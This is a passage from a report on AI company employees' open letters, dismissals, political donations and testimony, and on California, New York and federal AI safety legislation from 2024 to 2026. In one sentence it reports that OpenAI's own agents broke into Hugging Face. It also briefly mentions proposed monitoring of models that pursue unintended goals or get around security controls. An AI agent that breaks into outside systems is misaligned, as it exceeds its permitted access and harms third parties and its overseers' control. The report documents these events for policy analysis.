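The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work from inside the company. However, thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

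The rules on assessors talking to staff matter most here. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't tell an auditor something unflattering without the employer knowing. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October and told employees to share information with them except in specified categories, such as model designs. Korbak had asked companies to tell employees in advance what they may discuss, as Anthropic did here.

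### Comparing the cases

| Who spoke | Status at the time | What they disclosed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 signers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, 2024 | Current | An opinion on a bill | No penalty reported |
| Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Former | Criticism of OpenAI, mostly based on press reports | Public rebuttal |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Current | A security memo to the board and a document to outside researchers | Formal warning, then dismissal for an alleged leak |
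| Signers of the slowdown letter, July 2026 | Current | An opinion on policy | Endorsement by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Resigned as he spoke | Opinions and general impressions | Lost unvested equity by leaving |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, October 2026 | Current | Disputed: OpenAI alleged that they mishandled sensitive information | Dismissal |

In these cases, the companies disputed, ignored or endorsed employees' opinions, and when OpenAI dismissed people, it cited leaks or the mishandling of information. Companies may distinguish between opinions and secrets. Or information rules may give them a convenient reason to remove critics, since safety researchers who work with outsiders must constantly judge what they can share. Both explanations would often fit the same public record, and OpenAI has not released the details that might show which is correct.

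The difference between backing a bill and disclosing company information matters to lawmakers because the most useful evidence is often confidential. A failed test that convinced an engineer to back a bill would probably persuade a governor more than her signature would, but describing the test would put her job at much greater risk.

All the known dismissals in these disputes were at OpenAI. That could be because it treats critics more harshly than other companies do, but it has also received unusually close press attention, and its former staff have been unusually willing to speak. Google DeepMind had more current employees among the 2024 signers than any other company opposing the bill, but there is almost no public evidence of how it treated them.

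## Staff and employer positions on later bills, 2025–2026

Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, but on 8 September 2025 it endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED (2025). OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, so an employee who supported the bill was still going against the employer at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

### SB 53

SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, since it left the contents of safety plans to developers and gave them 15 days to report most incidents. In a September 2025 analysis, staff of the Assembly privacy committee called this a "very light-touch approach". By then amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other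 leading developers already followed, and would stop competitors from abandoning them under commercial pressure.

Anthropic softened its position on whistleblower protections somewhat. The bill's protections were wider than those Anthropic had asked for in 2024, because they covered reports of serious dangers even where a company had broken no rule. It now listed them among the bill's achievements.

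The industry's trade associations opposed that part of the bill. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for a field in which researchers often disagree about what is risky. The "Right to Warn" signers had wanted protection to cover those disagreements.

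The associations had a better argument about which companies the bill covered. The revenue threshold exempted smaller companies from the strictest duties, although a smaller company such as China's DeepSeek could build an equally risky model. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had made the same point.

The committee's list of SB 53's supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI had written publicly to Newsom in August 2025, arguing that large firms could absorb the cost of state rules but "early-stage teams often cannot", according to Fortune (2026). TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that OpenAI's policy unit lobbied against SB 53 and wanted uniform federal rules. The list therefore omitted one of the bill's most important opponents, and Meta's absence is equally poor evidence that it was neutral. TechNet and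 the Chamber of Progress, which had also spoken for the industry on SB 1047, both opposed SB 53 as then written.

The list of supporters includes more than 50 organisations but no letter from employees. One of the organisations was the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. TechCrunch quoted an unnamed AI safety leader who saw a growing split between OpenAI's government affairs team and its researchers. That is one person's impression, and researchers who disliked the lobbying did not necessarily support the bill.

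### OpenAI's subpoenas and Joshua Achiam

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Eleven days later, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of having used its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate the bill's supporters while legislators were still debating it.

OpenAI had sent subpoenas to Encode and six other non-profits that had criticised the company. According to TechCrunch, which cited NBC News, OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for communications about the group's support for SB 53. The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door* reported that Calvin had not handed over the documents.

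Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to understand why Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief in that case, so questions about Musk's involvement were reasonable. The request about SB 53 is harder to justify, because a group's reasons for supporting a safety bill have little to do with whether Musk's legal claims are sound. OpenAI might answer that it was checking whether Musk had paid for the campaign. The head of the Midas Project, another of the seven groups and also a supporter of SB 53, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had asked. The Decoder reported that he suspected the timing was due to OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit structure, which state regulators were about to rule on.

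Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company on the day Calvin made his accusation. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that his post was "possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the subpoenas did not "seem great". He said OpenAI could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

This was riskier than most signatures on a group letter, because Achiam was a senior employee who used his own name and acted alone. But he was objecting to how OpenAI had treated its critics, not to its position on SB 53, which was already law. He still worked at OpenAI in July 2026, when he signed a letter on slowing AI development. The copy of the signatories saved by akrolsmir lists no job title for him, so it does not show whether his role had changed.

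Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about these tactics (thezvi, *OpenAI #15*). If he was right, the lack of a wider protest is little evidence of what staff thought, because employees cannot object to lobbying and legal work they have not heard about. Most engineers have no reason to follow either.

### Other state laws and federal pre-emption

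New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California enacted SB 53, and the New York bill was stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and its whistleblower rules covered contractors as well as employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

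That request could mean a federal minimum that states can exceed, or a single national standard that bars stricter state laws. Under a single standard, Illinois could lose the mandatory outside audits in SB 315, and New York could lose its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Some Republicans in Congress first proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Amodei opposed it in a June 2025 opinion article. He argued that AI would change too quickly for a ten-year freeze and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He objected to pre-emption without a federal replacement, and his article left room for a federal standard that overrode state laws.

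The Senate rejected the ban in July 2025, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected it to return in a new form, with large technology companies still pushing for it. Supporters then tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, which analysts at the Institute for Law & AI thought was unlikely to work. They calculated that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic votes in the Senate, so its Republican backers would have to offer Democrats something in return. The obvious offer is real federal safety rules, so companies that want pre-emption have a reason to support such rules.

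OpenAI began to support state bills in California. In September 2026 it backed four, covering independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and protection for children who use chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that these bills were also settling the dispute over who may verify AI systems. That dispute concerned SB 813, a proposal for independent verification organisations.

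The description of the auditor bill fits AB 1405, written by Bauer-Kahan. According to an April 2025 summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would create a public register of AI auditors, set minimum standards for them, and protect auditors' employees who reported problems in certain cases. This would partly fill the gap that SB 53 left for outside testers.

In August 2026, OpenAI also proposed strengthening SB 53 itself. A critic named Kimura told Fortune that the changes would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument about small companies a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements.

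### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that Achiam signed. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. In another passage, which Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, they wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

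Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. That makes the letter easier for an employer to accept, because it blames the situation and not the company.

The list had grown to 1,324 names by early August, according to Willison. Even at launch, it had ten times as many names as the 2024 statement supporting SB 1047, and it contained only current employees, while the earlier statement included many former employees.

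| Company | Current employees who signed for SB 1047 in 2024 | Employees who signed in July 2026, at launch | Company's part in the 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not reported separately | 533 | Endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 15 | 330 | Endorsed it; chief scientist signed |
| Google | 19 (Google DeepMind) | 191 (all of Google) | General statement about safe development |
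| Meta | 3 | 62 | Chief scientist of its AI lab signed |

Several people, including Jan Leike and Chris Olah, signed both the 2024 statement and the 2026 letter. The letter's signatories also include Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

In 2024 the signers asked a governor to approve a specific bill that three of their employers opposed. The 2026 signers named no bill, and two of the largest employers agreed with them. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's statement said that development might one day become so fast that the world would need to slow it, thezvi reported.

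The letter's signers included recruiters, salespeople and infrastructure engineers, which is good evidence that concern had spread well beyond safety teams. The letter does little to show that employees were willing to oppose their employers. Lawmakers also had less to act on in 2026, because the letter made a general request to develop tools instead of backing a bill they could vote for.

At launch, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so they can hardly have feared punishment from the company for agreeing with him. They may have worried about harassment, family, immigration officials or future employers. Anonymity in the 2024 letters may likewise have had causes besides fear of retaliation, a common explanation for anonymous signatures.

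Some signers went further than their companies in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Employees also organised against their employers' plans on other subjects. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter asking for limits on military uses of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating a defence arrangement that Anthropic had refused (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

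### The companies ask for binding rules

Anthropic had begun changing its position before the July letter. On 4 June 2026 it became the first frontier developer to call for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. Within a week, Amodei published an essay saying that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to test frontier models as it does cars, aircraft and drugs, and to block or reverse the release of any that failed. In July 2024 Anthropic had objected to SB 1047 mainly because the state could act against a developer before any harm occurred, but Amodei was now asking for a stronger version of that power.

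OpenAI followed on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc lists Lehane's requests as including common testing standards, independent assessment, incident reports, monitoring for models that pursue unintended goals, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and safety evaluations that a model must pass before release. OpenAI had always said it preferred federal rules, but by its own description, the three federal bills it endorsed in 2024 contained almost none of these duties.

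Amodei set out more detail on 30 November, in what Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described as the second part of an essay he had published in September. As the Greek outlet InfoCom summarised them, he proposed five rules:

- companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them;
- government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out compulsory tests;
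- outside evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees;
- companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones;
- the government could block training or use when a model's abilities outgrew the available safeguards.

The last three go well beyond SB 1047, which had no waiting period and relied on yearly audits and the courts. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day waiting period voluntarily, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wanted the law to require. The difference illustrates Amodei's argument for legislation, since a company that waits alone loses time to its competitors.

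Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. A company gives up almost nothing by asking for strict rules until Congress passes them.

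David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the largest companies because smaller ones cannot afford them. He said the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses build. That objection is fair if the rules apply to every model, but much weaker if they cover only the few frontier developers, as SB 53's main duties do.

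### What still divides staff and employers

Some employees want more than their companies have requested. In late November, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. In his essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first and that developers could still make the technology safe. Greg Casar, who had defended the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, answered that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Employees who want to stop training may now be closer to Casar's position than to that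 of their own executives.

Pre-emption is the main dispute about legislation itself. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to be stricter and companies still liable for harm they cause even if they follow the new rules. OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress later turns into national law. The phrase leaves open whether a state could then pass stricter laws, which is the most important question for Illinois and New York.

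An employee could sign the July letter while supporting or opposing state laws, so it is not evidence of staff views on them. The 2024 signers, by contrast, thought that a state should regulate frontier AI when Congress had not. OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to their position by supporting California bills. Political spending may suggest the opposite, though, because Brockman is a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that has campaigned against state AI regulation.

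### Why the companies changed

One explanation is that staff pressure influenced the companies. They compete for researchers, and by 2026 many of those researchers had publicly said that AI might advance too fast. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Amodei confirmed part of the November reporting about staff concerns and said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He denied that a security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. These steps do not prove that employees forced the delay, but they are what a company would do if it took their concerns seriously.

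Alternatively, incidents, public opinion and elections may have moved both groups. This explanation fits OpenAI's record much better. In 2024, 15 of its employees publicly supported SB 1047. A year later, the company was lobbying against a weaker bill and sending subpoenas to some of that bill's supporters. It called for binding national rules seven weeks after disclosing that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident Altman said he felt "viscerally".

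In his June essay, Amodei also credited events, writing that evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable within months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious cybersecurity risks. Executives have a reason to prefer this explanation, since few want to admit that their staff pushed them. But Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause seven weeks before the July letter, so the letter cannot have caused the proposal.

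More current employees of Google than of OpenAI signed the 2024 statement, and 191 Google employees signed the 2026 letter, yet Google answered that letter with a general sentence about developing AI safely. If the number of signers determined what a company said, Google would have moved at least as far as OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The incident at OpenAI is a more plausible reason for the difference between the companies in 2026.

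Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which gave the companies another reason to speak about AI legislation. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that voters had signalled they were "unhappy about AI" and that Democratic leaders wanted a bill. A company that expects a law has good reason to propose its own version early, whatever its staff think. The elections came too late to directly explain Anthropic's June proposals or OpenAI's September ones, though both companies had access to opinion polls before then.

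Incidents therefore explain the timing better than staff pressure does, at least for OpenAI. Employees may still have shaped what the companies asked for, because they run the tests, investigate the failures and brief the executives who write the essays. They could have done this without signing a letter, and outsiders would have seen almost none of it.

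## Employee donations and internal pressure over political spending

Political donations are a public record of what some employees wanted from lawmakers. Federal campaigns and super PACs must name every donor who gives them more than $200 in total, along with the donor's employer and occupation. OpenAI researchers could sign the 2024 statement on SB 1047 anonymously, but a super PAC would have to name any who gave it $5,000. Filings in 2025 and 2026 showed that OpenAI's president and some of the company's researchers funded opposing sides in the same elections.

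### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that campaigns for candidates who want light regulation of AI and against some who want strict rules. When the group launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million in backing, would support candidates of both parties, and would side with White House adviser David Sacks. Its spokesperson says it wants a national framework for AI. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

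Leading the Future passes money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Another affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the group and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the first large donors to Leading the Future. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $12.5 million from him and $12.5 million from his wife, Anna, both on 12 September 2025. The couple gave about half of the $50.3 million the group took in that year. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, gave almost all the rest.

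Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give it another $25 million in 2026, for a total of $50 million. Some accounts use $50 million for the couple's actual gifts to two groups, $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

Brockman told WIRED that OpenAI's mission was "bigger than companies" and that he wanted to support politicians who backed AI despite its unpopularity, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He has also written that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation.

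### What OpenAI employees gave

OpenAI researchers gave money to three congressional candidates and two super PACs. One candidate was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran in New York in 2026, where Leading the Future campaigned against him. The others were Scott Wiener, who was running in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator.

Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance. Democratic organisers founded the group with tech workers' support to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that money. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores.

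| Recipient | From all OpenAI employees | Of which from Cerón Uribe |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 | $200,000 |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Campaigns of Bores, Wiener and Rutinel | About $220,000 | $28,000 |
| Total | About $635,000 | $428,000 |

Cerón Uribe provided about two-thirds of the total. The total is 2.5 percent of the $25 million that the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, or 0.8 percent without his share.

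More people gave directly to candidates. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, analysed federal filings up to June 2026 for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They found that 16 OpenAI employees had given $86,000 to Bores and 17 had given $93,000 to Wiener. Several people gave to both, so there were probably between 20 and 40 donors. By comparison, 330 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development.

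These figures are approximate. Mission Local found only two OpenAI donors to Guardrails Alliance, who gave $205,000, because some of the gifts Fearn counted had not yet appeared in filings. Cerón Uribe's $14,000 for Wiener is twice the usual individual limit for a primary and general election combined, so the campaign may have had to return part of it. The employers listed in filings can also be out of date. Transformer lists Cullen O'Keefe among OpenAI's donors to Bores, although SB 1047's sponsors described him as a former employee in 2024.

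Donors may like a candidate for many reasons, so a donation does not prove support for a particular bill. Still, a researcher in San Francisco has little local reason to fund a congressional primary in Manhattan, and the two main recipients wrote the country's best-known AI safety bills. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable. He also said that giving was an easy decision because Guardrails Alliance was pushing back against Brockman, his own company's president, and other technology billionaires.

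The donors are not typical of OpenAI's staff. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety, and suggested that effective altruism had encouraged AI company employees to give. The donors selected themselves, as the letters' signers did, and donation totals are even less representative of staff because a few people can give most of the money.

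A typical gift was not much of a sacrifice, because the legal maximum of $7,000 per candidate is small compared with pay that Transformer put in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cerón Uribe's $428,000 is a much more costly signal. The risk to the donors' careers was probably modest, because OpenAI had publicly said that staff were free to donate personally. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told Fearn that the gifts suggested employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

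### Staff who agreed with their employer

Anthropic's employees gave far more than OpenAI's. Five gave a combined $2.2 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, while Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Forty-five gave a total of $254,000 directly to Bores, and Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026, and at least $40 million by October. The staff donations are good evidence of how strongly these employees wanted regulation, but Anthropic wanted it too.

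At Google DeepMind, one person again accounted for most of the money. Mission Local counted at least $320,000 in federal donations from DeepMind staff, including $250,000 that Kate Woolverton, a software engineer, gave to Public First. Four people gave Wiener about $19,000, at least half of it from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in July over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Turner was more specific than most donors about the law he wanted, telling Mission Local he was partly worried that no law required AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government.

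### What the money bought

Money given directly to a campaign is worth more to a candidate than the same amount in a super PAC, because the candidate decides how to spend it and a super PAC may not coordinate its spending with the campaign. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that campaigns want money in their own accounts first and outside spending second. On that view, the $220,000 that OpenAI staff gave to candidates helped them more than its size suggests, though not as much as $25 million would.

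Bores narrowly lost his primary in June. Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that favour safeguards had spent more than $19 million for him, according to Fearn. Because he lost despite the larger spending on his side, the result is weak evidence of whether voters opposed AI regulation or whether Leading the Future's advertising worked.

Fortune (2026) concluded after the primary that AI companies were getting very little for their spending across 35 elections. A later New York Times analysis, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, found that candidates backed by the four main AI super PACs almost always won. Both could be true, because the groups often supported front-runners in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Backing a front-runner earns goodwill from a future member of Congress, which a few dozen researchers cannot buy on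 the same scale.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

The Brockmans' gifts became public when Leading the Future filed its report on 30 January 2026, and by February some OpenAI staff were uncomfortable with them. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement and said that the company had never had universal consensus. The unease was partly about the money for Trump's super PAC, not only about AI rules.

On 12 February Chris Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would not fund super PACs itself. Gold (2026), in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, reported that he said OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. Employees could support whom they liked. The memo did not settle whether lawmakers would see Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

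At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer. Staff had also objected to some of the company's own policy positions, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed the much stricter SB 315. The timing suggests that the complaints mattered, though the company also had reason to want a state law it could present as a model for Congress.

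On 1 June 2026 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which Jason Kwon had previewed to employees. The post said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that OpenAI had never donated to a super PAC, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". It also criticised astroturfing, which is disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one.

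Some staff were pleased with the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher and donor to Guardrails Alliance, who said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said that "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost". His comment suggests he was concerned that legislators might mistake the super PAC's views for those of OpenAI and its employees.

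The post left out some relevant history. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied it. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was "just one" of his four funders. He later said the "corporate funders all have a say".

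OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had funded the network, and an OpenAI spokesperson said Lehane was no longer involved. The super PAC's federal filing for 2025 lists the Brockmans as donors and no payment from OpenAI, which supports the denial for that group. Nobody can check whether OpenAI funded Build American AI, because its donors are secret. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If the head of an affiliate did that, a legislator could easily have done the same.

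Ten days after the post, Brockman wrote to staff on the company's Slack. He said he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, but the New York Times reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

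### Whether employees forced the decision

Two days later, Semafor published more of the internal messages in Lovely's (2026) *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. An Arabic summary, Emarat Al Youm's *رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط الموظفين* (2026), describes widespread anger among engineers and researchers, who warned managers that the super PAC was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic. Managers accepted that the company's reputation had suffered.

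Brockman's own words are the best evidence for the headline. He regretted the distraction among "people here", and he told staff about his decision to stop giving within weeks of their confrontation with Lehane. He could have stopped without telling them, so he presumably expected the news to calm them.

Other facts make "forced" too strong. Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not come by the end of March, well before the May meeting. Staff unease in February could have caused the delay, but so could Brockman's own doubts. The Wall Street Journal reported that he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may already have been reluctant, in which case employees gave him another reason to act on his doubts.

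Outside the company, a campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his support for Trump, which also "reflected on the company". Representative Greg Casar credited progressives with making the super PAC toxic, while Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

The staff donations to Guardrails Alliance probably did not influence the decision. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reported the group's launch on 19 June, eight days after Brockman's message, and WIRED revealed the employees' donations in mid-July. Donations to Bores and Wiener had started earlier, but they were small and attracted little attention.

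Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had doubled their contribution to $50 million by October, so the Brockmans' withdrawal probably had more to do with OpenAI than with any general loss of confidence in the group. This comparison cannot separate employees' influence from customers', because an investment firm has neither a research staff that might leave for Anthropic nor millions of chatbot subscribers who might cancel. In July and August, Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into four super PACs, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments". No comparable staff revolt at Meta became public, which suggests that donors could also retreat for other reasons.

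The threat of departures was plausible. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees' talent is hard to replace, which gives them considerable power in the labour market. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic at about the time of the May meeting, though he did not blame the super PAC. It is unclear whether anyone left over Brockman's donations.

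Staff pressure probably explains why Brockman told employees in June that he would stop donating, and it may have been the deciding factor. He also gave up little by stopping. He kept $25 million and did not disown the group's aims, ask for his first gift back or rule out giving again.

### The effect on Leading the Future

Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), while Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000. The missing $25 million would have increased Leading the Future's reserves by about 80 percent. Even without it, the group was spending in at least 48 congressional races by October. The candidates it backed included Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who supports federal pre-emption.

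Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 soon after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions to defeat its author. Transformer noted that both changes followed OpenAI's own, and that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both laws. If OpenAI's shift influenced the super PAC, employees who had complained about the company's policies may have indirectly affected its positions. But the network gave up little by endorsing the bills, because New York had already enacted the RAISE Act and Illinois legislators had already passed SB 315. It also continued to fund candidates who opposed strict rules.

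## Insiders as witnesses at legislative hearings

Hearings let lawmakers question insiders, which signatures and donations do not. Former insiders testified at a US Senate hearing in September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, and at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology met on 17 September, eight days after the employees' statement on SB 1047 and twelve days before the veto. Its chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had already proposed a framework for federal AI law that included licences for developers of high-risk systems, an independent oversight body, disclosure of AI-generated content, and liability for harm. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal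 & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office. Hawley said executives had given the subcommittee "rosy predictions" in which they had a financial interest, and he wanted to test those predictions against accounts from people who had worked inside the companies.

Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, reproduced the session. Four people testified under oath:

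- William Saunders had spent three years researching how to control AI systems at OpenAI.
- Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023 but had never been an employee.
- Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face.
- David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He now advised a California group that drafts technology bills.

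Nobody at the hearing mentioned SB 1047, including Saunders, who had urged Newsom to sign it less than four weeks earlier. When Blumenthal invited comments on "the California law", he meant Harris's work on election deepfakes. The senators had no vote on SB 1047. California's committees had also finished with it, so its supporters could no longer testify at a hearing in Sacramento.

#### What the witnesses knew first-hand

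Saunders gave the most striking inside information, saying that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers bypass access controls and steal GPT-4. He also said the company promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work would fit. He attached the "Right to Warn" letter to his testimony (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). The letter asserted that companies held important non-public information but gave no example.

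His forecasts depended less on inside knowledge. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophically dangerous system within about three years, and said many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. That is useful evidence of what staff believed, but not of whether they were right. He also warned that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 days earlier, seven months after he resigned, so he was probably relying on what the company had published.

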